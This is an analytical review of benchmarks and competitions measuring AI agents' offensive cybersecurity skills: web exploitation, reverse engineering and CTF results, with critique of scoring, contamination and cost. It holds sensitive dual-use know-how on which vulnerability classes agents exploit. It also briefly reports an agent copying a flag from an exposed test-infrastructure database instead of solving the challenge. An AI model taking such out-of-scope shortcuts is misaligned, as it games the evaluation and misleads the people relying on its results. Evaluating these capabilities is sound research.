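The paper's counts don't fully support these explanations. The planner identified the right flaw in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents failed to exploit it in only four of those, three of which were the cross-site scripting challenges. The planner identified the right flaw in just one of the eight other failures. Losing track of a long attack can therefore explain at most one of the four failures in command injection and blind SQL injection, because the plan was wrong from the start in at least three of them.

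The missing browser only partly explains the failures. In one cross-site scripting run, the single agent had found a gap in the site's filter by step 31 but never used it. It spent much of the rest of the run searching the site's image files for the flag.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Later results contradict Bouchari and colleagues' suggestion that the shared ceiling of 19 reflects fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice on all 104 XBOW challenges, again giving it only a web address. Codex solved an average of 67% with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a budget of $5 per challenge, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5, but would still have solved 89 of the 104 within $0.75.

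GPT-5.5 solved every command-injection challenge in both attempts and succeeded in 96% of its attempts at cross-site scripting. Even GPT-5, which the purpose-built harnesses used, succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts at the seven business-logic challenges. If those seven include the three challenges that those harnesses failed to solve, GPT-5 succeeded in at least half of its attempts at those three. Some of the "fundamental" limits were therefore probably limits of the harnesses.

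A purpose-built harness can still help. MAPTA, which divides the work between several agents, had earlier solved 77% of the challenges with GPT-5, ten percentage points more than Codex. Security advice in the prompt did not help Codex, which solved 70 challenges per pass with its normal prompt and between 58 and 68 with two security-specific prompts. However, luck plays a large part in any single pass. GPT-5 solved 70 challenges each time, but only 59 of them were the same.

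The lack of published solutions does not fully protect these challenges from contamination. XBOW's public release includes the source code of every application, according to *Mako* (2026), so a model may have seen the flawed code in training. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for each run so that models could not rely on memorized flags, but they acknowledge that a model could still know how a challenge works. Bouchari and colleagues kept their solutions private but published their agents' records, and later models could learn from those. Some of GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 could come from such exposure.

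### When the agent has to choose a target

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud-security company Wiz's research team, covers ten challenges based on real break-ins, including attacks on a bank and an airline. A professional tester solved all ten first, to check that they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine.

That score includes three challenges in which the models found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular count these as solved because an attacker can try again. The expected cost per success, including failed runs, was under $1 for six of the nine challenges and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

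The agents worked quickly whenever the site contained a clue they recognized. In the bank challenge, one agent identified the software from the format of an error page and found the flag in six steps. The challenges they struggled with required a wider search. One site had left a folder of uploads open to the public. The agents wrote their own lists of folder names instead of using a standard tool, and when the list lacked the right name, they moved on to more sophisticated attacks and failed. The one challenge that no model solved required searching public code repositories for leaked passwords, but the agents never looked outside the site.

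Wiz Research and Irregular then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges, without saying which site to attack. The agents often found several flags, but never all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested each superficially, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs. *CTFExplorer* (2026), which tests agents on several web targets at once, similarly found that their performance depended on how they handled wrong hypotheses.

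In a real incident, an agent also failed to find how an attacker had got into a company's server, after an hour and about 500 tool calls. A human investigator found an exposed control panel in about five minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent started from three folders that an earlier search had turned up, while the human watched it fail and then ran a search with almost six times as many names. But the agent could also have run a wider search, and it stayed with the three folders.

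These results date from mid-to-late 2025 and come from two companies that sell security services. In one case, an agent found an exposed database that belonged to the test system rather than the challenge, and copied the flag from it. The testers later fixed the exposure.

### BB Arena

The November 2026 results in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* are much lower, although the models are newer. The benchmark has 100 private web and API labs (an API is the interface that programs use to access a site). Agents get no source code or hints. Each lab has four stages, called rungs, from the first break-in to the end of the attack. A rung counts only if the lab registers the action and the agent's record contains the exact proof, and a lab counts only if the agent proves all four rungs. Agents get a second try at labs they fail.

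| Model | Labs completed, of 100 | Rungs proved, of 400 | Cost per completed lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | $41.97 |
| Grok 4.6 | 21 | 175 | $19.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $1.59 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 152 | $41.55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 | $14.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 129 | $16.19 |

Opus 5 completed 22 of the 100 labs, but it proved at least one rung in at least 52. The completed labs account for 88 of its 178 rungs. It proved at most three rungs in each of the other labs, so the remaining 90 must come from at least 30 of them.

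The table omits Google's models, Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, and BB Arena left 11 of the 31 configurations it tested unranked because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs. The top score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the strongest models can do.

A time limit may also have held scores down. Fourteen of the 20 ranked configurations averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per lab, even though some generated text more than five times as fast as others. Such similar times would be unlikely if the agents had all stopped on their own.

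The operator also sells labs for training AI models, so it benefits if developers conclude their models are weak at this kind of work. As with Anthropic's private challenges, outsiders can't check whether every lab works. A developer that buys similar labs for training could also raise its score without improving as much on other web targets.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5's results are the best evidence that the targets matter more than the model. Dhakal and colleagues found that it could solve 92% of the XBOW challenges using Codex. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with Codex on 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws, and it found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws. The agent received only an address for each application and had to find as many of its flaws as it could. Each application had about seven on average.

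Hints, which at their most detailed name the vulnerable page and the type of flaw, raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 33.0%. Having to find the target therefore explains part of the low score, but GPT-5.5 still failed on two thirds of the flaws with hints. Exploiting a flaw in a full-sized application seems considerably harder than exploiting one in a small challenge. The score also excludes valid flaws that agents found but that were not on the list, including previously unknown ones.

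| Test | What the agent is given | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhakal and colleagues | Address of a small application | One flag, in a single attempt | 92% |
| Wiz Research and Irregular | Address of one site | One flag, in at least some runs | 90% |
| Bouchari and colleagues | Address of a small application | One flag, in up to three runs | 63% |
| BB Arena | A lab, with no hints | Proof of all four stages, in up to two attempts | 22% |
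| Liu and colleagues | Address of a real application | Proof of each flaw | 16% |

Requiring four stages lowers a score sharply even if no single stage is very hard. Suppose an agent has the same chance q of completing each stage it reaches. It then completes all four stages of a lab with probability q⁴, and it completes q + q² + q³ + q⁴ stages per lab on average. For Opus 5, q⁴ is 0.22, so q is about 0.68. This gives an expected 170 stages over 100 labs, close to the actual 178. The calculation is crude because the labs surely vary in difficulty, but it shows that a 22% score is compatible with succeeding at each stage about two times in three. An agent with the same q would score 68% on a test that stopped after the first stage.

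Access to source code helps explain why web challenges have looked easy in ordinary CTF sets, which often include the source. It can't explain the differences within the table, because the agent starts without the source in all five tests. David and Gervais (2026) measured the effect of source access in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built ten web applications, each with one flaw and at most 44 lines of code, and ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2 on them in five harnesses. The agents found and proved the flaw in 88% of runs when they could read the source and 61% when they could not. The gap could be wider in a real application, where the source also reveals pages that no link leads to.

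The same study supports the belief that web challenges are easier than attacking compiled programs. On ten similarly small binary services, agents succeeded in 46% of runs with the source code and 5% without it. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* also supports this belief, but less strongly. Its top seven agents score 67% to 91% in web security and 55% to 66% on vulnerabilities in code.

### Which web flaws agents find and which they miss

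The next table combines results by class from David and Gervais and from Dhakal and colleagues. The two source-code columns each show 15 runs on a single application, so they reflect that application as much as the class. The XBOW columns average two attempts at 6 to 23 challenges, some of which belong to several classes.

| Class of flaw | With source | Without source | GPT-5 on XBOW | GPT-5.5 on XBOW |
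|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 100% | 100% | 75% | 92% |
| Path traversal | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Template injection | 100% | 73% | 50% | 92% |
| Command injection | 100% | 67% | 68% | 100% |
| Insecure direct object reference | 73% | 67% | 70% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| XML external entities | 100% | 47% | – | – |
| Login token with unchecked signature | 100% | 40% | – | – |
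| Cross-site request forgery | 53% | 33% | – | – |
| Missing permission check | 53% | 20% | – | – |
| Business logic | – | – | 79% | 86% |
| Arbitrary file upload | – | – | 50% | 92% |
| Insecure deserialization | – | – | 50% | 83% |
| Local file inclusion | – | – | 58% | 75% |

Agents are most reliable when a standard test produces a visible sign of the flaw. If a site passes input straight to its database, for example, one unexpected character may cause an error that reveals the problem, and agents know the usual tests well. They are also good at finding exposed documentation, databases and diagnostic pages.

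Agents do worse when the flaw is something the site fails to do. A missing permission check causes no error, so the agent has to work out who should have been allowed to see the page. Cross-site request forgery, where another site triggers an action in a logged-in user's name, also involves a missing check, because the site doesn't confirm where the request came from. In David and Gervais's tests, agents did worst on these two classes even when they could read the code. They always found unchecked login tokens when they had the source code, but usually missed them without it.

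GPT-5.5 has no obvious weakness among the classes that Dhakal and colleagues list. Its lowest score is 75%, for local file inclusion (getting a site to load a file it shouldn't), but that is nine successes in 12 attempts and could easily be chance. Cross-site scripting, which looked impossible for agents without a browser, is now among its best classes. It is still unclear whether agents can exploit race conditions, since the only evidence by class is the one challenge that both GPT-5 and Claude Code failed.

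## Reverse-engineering challenges, stage by stage

By 2025, the best agents had solved fewer than a third of the reverse-engineering challenges in the full NYU CTF Bench. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all six in Anthropic's suite, with 30 attempts at each. Scores like these don't show where in the process an agent gets stuck. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided the process into eight stages and recorded which stages each agent reached.

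### From the first look to the flag

The stages come from studies of how human analysts work. Take a program that scrambles a password and compares the result with stored bytes. A solver who went through every stage would do the following:

1. **Triage:** identify the type of file, the processor it runs on and any protections.
2. **Surface mapping:** run a disassembler or decompiler to see the program's functions.
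3. **Control flow:** find the test that decides whether the program accepts the password.
4. **Recognising the algorithm:** notice, for example, a loop that combines each character with a constant.
5. **Naming the algorithm:** identify the loop as a known method, such as the RC4 cipher.
6. **Extracting the constraints:** state exactly what a valid password must satisfy, such as its length and the value required at each position.
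7. **Building a solver:** write a script that reverses the scrambling, or give the constraints to a tool that searches for a matching input.
8. **Flag:** submit the correct flag.

Triage, mapping, building a solver and submitting the flag leave traces in the agent's commands, so fixed rules can usually detect them. The other four stages require understanding, so a language model grades them by reading the record. The model is not told whether the agent succeeded, and it must quote the step that earns the credit.

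To check the scoring, one of the researchers labelled 15 runs by hand. The labels matched all 60 decisions made by fixed rules and 53 of the 60 made by the language model. Agreement with the model was lowest for extracting constraints, at 12 out of 15. In six of the seven disagreements, the model gave no credit for understanding that the researcher saw in the run, so the figures for the stages it scored are probably somewhat low.

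### Solve rates for nine models

Benkraouda and colleagues tested four Claude models and five from the GPT-5 family, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Of the 88 challenges, 27 came from picoCTF and 61 from NYU's collection. Every agent used the D-CIPHER harness, normally with a $3 spending cap, and got one attempt at each challenge per prompt.

Four of the models also ran with three alternative prompts. One told the agent to keep a list of facts and open hypotheses, ReAct had it write a thought before each action, and Reflexion had it criticise its failed attempts. The table's counts are calculated from the published rates, which imply that a few NYU runs are missing.

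| Model | picoCTF, plain prompt | NYU, plain prompt | NYU, best of four prompts | Both sets, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25/27 (93%) | 28/58 (48%) | 32/58 (55%) | 53/85 (62%) |
| GPT-5 | 24/27 (89%) | 23/59 (39%) | 27/58 (47%) | 47/86 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 22/27 (81%) | 20/59 (34%) | 27/59 (46%) | 42/86 (49%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22/27 (81%) | 16/58 (28%) | 21/58 (36%) | 38/85 (45%) |

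With the plain prompt, Opus 4.7 had the highest overall solve rate of the nine models and GPT-5.3 Codex had the lowest. The 55% on NYU challenges is slightly inflated because it is the best of four results, and some of the variation between prompts is luck.

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't reliably better at reverse engineering, partly because the small GPT-5 nano solved 48 of 85 challenges and the full GPT-5 solved 47 of 86. One extra solve is very weak evidence when each model had a single attempt.

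GPT-5.3 Codex solved the fewest challenges, even though it reached more stages on average than any other model. It used the tools well and wrote working scripts, but often stopped before using them to get the flag, and 98% of its failures ended with it giving up.

### Where solved and failed runs part

The next table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, with all the models combined.

| Stage | NYU, solved | NYU, failed | picoCTF, solved | picoCTF, failed |
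|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Surface mapping | 64% | 82% | 6% | 36% |
| Control flow | 54% | 54% | 67% | 82% |
| Recognising the algorithm | 76% | 46% | 77% | 95% |
| Naming the algorithm | 44% | 21% | 41% | 69% |
| Extracting the constraints | 49% | 19% | 59% | 80% |
| Building a solver | 81% | 54% | 71% | 92% |

On the NYU challenges, agents were just as likely to understand the control flow in failed runs as in solved runs. However, they recognised the algorithm in 76% of solved runs and 46% of failed runs, and extracted the constraints in 49% and 19% respectively. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore identify comprehension as the bottleneck, rather than the early inspection or the final scripting.

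That seems broadly right, though the gap in building a solver is almost as wide, at 27 points. Some of that gap probably follows from the earlier trouble. Of the failed runs, 54% produced a solver but only 19% had extracted the constraints, so at least 35% wrote a solver without first working out what it had to satisfy.

The comparison also mixes easy and hard challenges. Solved runs will mostly be on easier programs, where the algorithm is also easier to recognise. Showing that recognising the algorithm leads to success would require comparing solved and failed runs on the same challenge.

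About half of the solved NYU runs got no credit for extracting the constraints. The judge's strictness may explain some of these. In others, the agent may have found a shortcut, such as letting the program do the calculation and then reading the result.

Shortcuts are even more common on picoCTF, where failed runs reached every stage except the flag at least as often as solved runs did. Most of those challenges are easy and come with source code, and only 6% of the solved runs included a disassembler or decompiler stage. A 93% score on picoCTF is therefore poor evidence of skill at reading compiled programs.

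Solved runs were also much shorter than failed ones, with medians of 1.9 and 12.2 minutes on the NYU challenges. In solved runs, agents tended to move from reading the program to writing a script, while in failed runs they repeated commands and analysed the whole program again. GPT-5 restarted its analysis almost ten times per NYU run on average, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 4.7.

### Whether more resources would help

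Half of all 852 failed runs ended when the agent spent its budget, a quarter when it gave up, and 19% when it reached the limit on planning rounds. This makes it look as though larger allowances would help. Benkraouda and colleagues tested that by rerunning failures with one limit relaxed at a time:

| Model | Change | Failures rerun | Solved on the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Told to persist | 47 | 15% |
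| GPT-5.3 Codex | Told to persist, and not allowed to give up | 41 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 28 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | Budget raised from $3 to $5 | 29 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | Planning rounds raised from 30 to 50 | 9 | 11% |

With the changes, only 10% to 15% of the failures succeeded when rerun, or about 19 of 154. Benkraouda and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents lack competence rather than resources.

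Because the failures weren't rerun under the original limits, some of the rescued runs might have succeeded by luck without any change, which would make the case for the paper's view even stronger. With 28 reruns, the data are compatible with a rescue rate for Opus 4.7 of anywhere from 6% to 31%.

But the budget increase from $3 to $5 was too small to rule out a lack of resources, whereas AISI found large gains on long cyber tasks when it raised the token limit twentyfold. Many of the reruns that still failed used up the larger budget or ran into a different limit.

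In some cases, changing the prompt helped more than raising the limits. GPT-5.4 solved 27 NYU challenges with ReAct and 20 with the plain prompt, at the same budget. If the seven extra solves aren't luck, the model already had the ability and budget for them but used both poorly with the plain prompt.

The harness may also contribute to the repeated analysis. D-CIPHER's executors often re-read each other's files, and Benkraouda and colleagues used no other harness, so they can't tell how much of the repetition is due to the model.

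The effect of reasoning more before acting differed between models. Opus 4.7's solve rate on the NYU challenges fell from 52% at low reasoning effort to 45% at the highest setting tested. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex did worst at medium effort and best at the highest. These results are hard to interpret because the budget was fixed, so a model that reasoned longer at each step could take fewer steps.

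The results show that a little more money, a few more rounds or an instruction to keep going won't fix most failures, but they don't rule out that a much larger budget would.

### Recited flags and renamed challenges

Write-ups for many of these challenges are online, so Benkraouda and colleagues ran two tests for memorization. In one, they gave each model only a challenge's description and asked for the flag. Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each got at least four consecutive characters right in 26% of cases. No model produced a complete NYU flag, and none partially matched more than 3.3% of them.

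The exact matches are strong evidence that Opus 4.7 had memorised some flags. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags are often phrases related to the puzzle, and a good guess could share four characters with the real flag.

The other test took challenges that a model had already solved and changed either the name or the wording of the description, leaving the program alone. On picoCTF, solve rates fell by at most five points. The losses on NYU challenges were larger:

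| Model | Loss after renaming | Loss after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 19 points | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 30 points | 25 points |

These losses could mean that the models relied on familiar names and descriptions, but the test has no control group of unchanged challenges. It includes only challenges the model had already solved, so the score on a rerun can only stay level or fall. For comparison, GPT-5 failed 16% of the XBOW web challenges it had solved the first time, even though they were unchanged.

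Ordinary variation could therefore explain much of the drop, though GPT-5's 30-point drop looks rather large for that. Variation would also explain why the picoCTF scores barely moved, since agents solve easy challenges more consistently. Without this explanation, the results of the two tests conflict, because agents recited more on picoCTF but were more sensitive to wording on NYU challenges.

The models still solved most of the challenges they had solved before the changes, so they weren't just looking up answers by challenge title. But a model that had read a write-up might still recognise the program itself. Ruling that out requires testing on programs written after the model was trained.

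### Fresh programs in CrackMeBench

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tests agents on crackmes, small programs written for reverse-engineering practice. The solver usually has to find a password the program accepts or write a key generator, a script that produces a valid serial number for any username. David and Gervais generated 12 new crackmes from templates, with fresh passwords and constants, so the models could not have memorised the answers. They tested the key generators on hidden usernames to catch agents that had copied one working example.

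Each agent had five minutes and standard tools but no internet access. It could submit three answers, which the benchmark scored by running them against the original program.

| Programs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier generated ones | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Six harder generated ones | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| All 12 generated ones | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Eight public crackmes | 3 | 2 | 1 |

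GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 generated programs, which shows that it can reverse-engineer programs at this level without memorised solutions. But the techniques are standard, and each program has only 17 to 54 lines of source code.

All three models did worse on the eight public crackmes, even though solutions to them may be online. The public programs are more varied and often more complicated, and this difficulty seems to have outweighed any help from memorized solutions.

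Every success came on the first submission, and David and Gervais classify every failure as a timeout with nothing submitted. Some agents had found the code that checks the password but kept exploring. GPT-5.5 was quicker to write a small script, test its answer and submit it, much like the agents in the successful NYU runs.

The five-minute limit probably made the differences between models look larger than they are. Opus 4.7 took 258 seconds to solve one challenge, so a slightly slower run would have counted as a failure. It was also slow at each step, running only eight commands before time ran out on a program with misleading branches. David and Gervais didn't test longer limits, so it isn't clear how many of Opus 4.7's five failures on generated programs were due to the time limit.

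Agents also had trouble with programs whose compiled files include a lot of the programming language's supporting code. No model solved the hardest generated program, a key-generator task written in Rust, and only GPT-5.5 solved a similar one in Go. Their source code is no longer than that of the C programs, but the supporting code makes the compiled files about 27 and 86 times as large, respectively. The agent has to find a few dozen relevant lines within all that code.

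Larger programs were also difficult for models from early 2026. *CREBench* (2026) tests eight models on compiled programs that use cryptography and average about 500 lines. Each challenge has four parts worth 25 points each, and the score is the best of three attempts. The best model recovered 59% of the flags and averaged 64 points, compared with 92 for a team of three human experts.

### Long reverse engineering in late 2026

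Flare-On is an annual contest in which people work alone through increasingly hard reverse-engineering puzzles (Harbour, *Announcing the 11th Annual Flare-On Challenge*, 2024). The 2025 contest lasted four weeks. About a day before it closed, 273 of more than 4,000 players had finished all nine challenges (nickharbour, *FLARE-On 12 Challenge Solutions*, 2025). SuperFashi reports finishing sixth after around three days' work (*Flare-On 12 Write-Up*, 2025).

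Those figures show how long this kind of work takes people, not how well AI agents do it. The best evidence on agents comes from SRE-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). It has 19 private programs averaging about 17,000 lines, including games, file compressors, device firmware and harmless imitations of malware. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing them from scratch.

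The researchers compiled the programs in different ways and added protections to some, which produced 262 versions. Each version has six tasks and counts as solved only if the agent completes all of them. If the program is a game, for example, the agent must trigger hidden behaviours that ordinary play can't reach.

Spence and colleagues tested the public versions of eight models, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours. The table shows six of them. The percentages exclude runs that produced no gradable result, usually because the model refused or its context window filled up.

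| Model | Versions graded, of 262 | Solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 (82%) | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 (31%) | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 (27%) | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 (13%) | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 (4%) | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 (1%) | $0.50 |

GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 small programs in CrackMeBench within five minutes, but only 4% of the tasks here. The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, but Spence and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison using three file compressors. GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of a private compressor with about 1,100 lines and all eight versions of a compressor based on public code with about 200 lines changed. When the compressor was both private and full-sized, GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven.

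A model can reverse-engineer a short program it has never seen, or a program whose public source it probably saw in training, and still fail on a long, unfamiliar one. Most reverse-engineering challenges in older CTF sets are short, public or both, so high scores on them can hide this weakness.

GPT-6 Astra has largely overcome this difficulty on programs of this size. Its 82% score excludes 81 versions, mostly because of safety refusals, and no firmware or game run produced a gradable result. If all 81 counted as failures, its score would be 57%. But when OpenAI tested it without safeguards or a budget limit, it solved 88% of versions in one attempt and 99% within four. In similar tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82% in one attempt and 98% within four.

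In the tests without a budget limit, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt success rate from 6% at medium effort to 56% at maximum. With four attempts, it reached 69%, according to OpenAI figures cited by Popular AI (2026) in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*. The low score at medium effort therefore can't reflect a fixed limit on the model's competence. Benkraouda and colleagues' conclusion about resources may still hold for older models with small budgets, but it doesn't generalise to newer ones.

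Protections such as encrypting code until it is needed and detecting when the program is running in a debugger remain a serious obstacle for most models. Claude Fable 5.1 completed an average of 5.3 of the six tasks without protections and 0.3 on comparable versions with them. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.7 to 2.5, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.1.

Weaker models also depend heavily on function names. Removing those names cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%, but made no difference to GPT-6 Astra. Compiler optimisation, which has traditionally made analysis harder for humans, hardly affected the four strongest models.

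Even the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts in the tests without limits, and it solved 69 of the versions on some attempts but not others. This matters little in a CTF, where an agent can usually check a flag by submitting it. An analyst studying real malware has no such check and would have to work out which attempt to trust.

The 262 versions in SRE-Bench come from only 19 programs, which outsiders can't inspect. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Commercial software can run to millions of lines, far more than any program in SRE-Bench.

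## Cryptography and binary exploitation in live competitions

SRE-Bench keeps its programs private so that models can't have seen them in training. Live competitions offer similar protection for a day or two, because their challenges are new to everyone who enters. Agents and people also face the same challenges. However, the results are limited as evidence because a scoreboard lists the flags each team submitted, but not how much of the work an agent did.

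### Claude's results in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in five puzzle competitions in 2025:

| Competition | Month | Challenges solved | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI vs Human | March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | April | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | 0 | – |
| Airbnb (invited technology companies) | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

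Claude solved nearly everything in the contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, and nothing at PlaidCTF less than three weeks later. Difficulty explains the difference better than category does. PlaidCTF included binary exploitation (pwn), while Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes a contest focused on cryptography and reverse engineering. But Claude failed the reverse-engineering challenges at PlaidCTF too, and about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

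Claude worked alone in the Hack The Box contest after an Anthropic researcher started it 32 minutes late. Five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges. None solved the last one, which only about 14% of the participating human teams solved. Hack The Box guessed that this challenge required copying a running program's memory or undoing heavy obfuscation, but had not confirmed either.

At Airbnb's 2025 contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place, then solved only two more in two days. Anthropic also entered Claude in two defensive contests, which have no puzzle categories. It came 10th of 28 teams in one and 6th of 9 in the other.

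### Neurogrid, November 2025

Neurogrid, another Hack The Box competition, had 36 challenges in nine categories, with separate contests for AI and human teams. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) lists the results by challenge for an agent that finished fifth. The agent solved all four reverse-engineering challenges, three of four in cryptography, three of four in web and two of four in pwn.

No AI team solved the other two pwn challenges, which Hack The Box rated medium and hard. The only other challenge that no AI team solved was a hard blockchain challenge. The best human team solved all three. If the three unsolved challenges had been picked at random from the 36, at least two would have been in pwn about 3% of the time. Many people had predicted that AI would be weak in pwn, so this result is reasonably good evidence of a real weakness in late 2025, though it is based on four pwn challenges.

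People did some of the work even in a contest for AI teams. Hack The Box describes the teams as having human oversight, and 0ca worked interactively with a model on five challenges. None of the five was in cryptography or pwn, where 0ca's solves came from an agent running by itself.

The winning agent, CAI, from the company Alias Robotics, found 41 of the 45 flags. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compares CAI's speed with people's on 54 challenges. CAI took 28 hours in total on the binary exploitation (pwn) challenges, while people took 22, and it took more than twice as long as people in cryptography. It was hundreds of times faster than people in forensics and reverse engineering.

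That would make cryptography a weakness, contrary to common belief, but the human times are hard to trust. People supposedly spent almost ten days in total on the "very easy" challenges and about three hours on the "insane" ones. The totals probably include long periods when nobody was working.

Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 Neurogrid AI teams with 958 human teams. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios within each category. The average ratio was highest in secure coding (5.15) and lowest in forensics (1.68). The written results include no figure for cryptography or binary exploitation.

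The ratio measures AI teams' advantage over human teams, not the share of challenges solved, and it depends on which human teams are compared. It averaged 3.2 across all active teams but only 1.69 among the top 5%. According to the report, elite human teams nearly match AI teams in reverse engineering, but the ratio it gives for that category is 2.17, above the elite average.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, has no results by category. It reports that in another of the company's competitions, 17 of the top 25 teams in 2026 had at least one agent account, and 15 teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025. Those teams also included people, and the challenges changed from year to year, so the rise can't be credited to agents alone.

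### The University of Warwick study

In a July 2026 study, Macaulay and colleagues at the University of Warwick, who run a student society's competition programme, describe what models could and couldn't solve after the winter. They drew on published benchmarks, observation of competitions in the 2025–26 season, public discussions among players and three interviews. Some of the observation comes from their own experience competing in cryptography, web and pwn.

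The three interviewees, who appear under pseudonyms, mostly discussed fairness and learning. Elmer, who plays cryptography at national-team level, accepts AI as a way to look things up but thinks agents ruin competitions. He finds it demotivating that every challenge now has dozens of solves. Jammy, who has competed for several years, had meant to learn cryptography but found that a model could do it all. Hani, who designs challenges, regards AI as just a tool, but senior players have told organisers they won't compete unless AI is banned.

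Macaulay and colleagues offer the interviews as illustrations, not as a survey, and one participant had seen an outline of their argument beforehand. The map itself relies mainly on solves in live competitions:

| Category | What models solve reliably | What still resists |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Classical attacks, known weaknesses in RSA, servers that leak information about decrypted messages, basic misuse of the AES cipher | Complex elliptic-curve isogenies, advanced lattice-based schemes, custom mathematical obfuscation, anything that needs a new algebraic result |
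| Web | Common injection flaws, guessable record numbers, badly configured login tokens, server-side request forgery | Request smuggling, logic flaws unique to one application, race conditions, heavily obfuscated browser code |
| Binary exploitation | Most standard stack and heap challenges, browser exploitation | The hardest kernel challenges, obscure targets |

The stack and the heap are areas of memory where a running program keeps its data. The kernel is the core of an operating system. An isogeny is a kind of map between elliptic curves. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions.

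The map is useful as an informed account by CTF players, but it has no solve rates, so a reader can't tell whether "reliably" means nine times in ten or once for each technique. The researchers call it a snapshot and expect the boundary to keep moving. The web row already looks too cautious in places, since GPT-5.5 solved XBOW's business-logic challenges in most of its attempts. Those challenges may be less unusual than the flaws Macaulay and colleagues have in mind, though.

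### DiceCTF and Insomni'hack

DiceCTF's qualifier ran for 24 hours on 7–8 March 2026. CTFtime (2026) gives it a weight of 100, far above the averages of 32 and 40 for the two groups of events in *CTFusion*. Macaulay and colleagues regard its pwn challenges as some of the hardest in any competition. They report that models solved all of them except the hardest, a Linux kernel problem. Teams that openly credited their agents were the first to solve several medium cryptography challenges.

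The study doesn't count the pwn challenges, name the models or cite a scoreboard. Other people involved in the event support the general picture but not the specific claim about pwn. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026), who played in the qualifier, describes a widespread view that nobody could place well without having models do some of the solving. The security company OtterSec, which sponsored the event, wrote in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that only very hard challenges are still too difficult for models.

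Another player, u1f383 (2026), reports in *dicectf 2026 corkelslop* that they spent 12 hours on a Linux kernel challenge there. It may be the one that survived, but u1f383 doesn't mention how models did on it.

Even if the account is accurate, it combines the best results of many teams. If 50 teams' agents each had an independent 10% chance of solving a challenge, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time, and the challenge would count as one that models can solve. DiceCTF also had no policy on AI, so people could choose the targets, spot wrong turns and supply ideas. The near-sweep shows what skilled players with agents could do in March 2026, and an agent alone could have done much worse.

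At Insomni'hack, another 2026 event, Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The three it didn't solve had unusual obstacles. One involved about eight gigabytes of data, which organisers had to hand out physically. Another was a video game that a player had to operate by hand on a real console. The third required a player to persuade the organisers to give something away.

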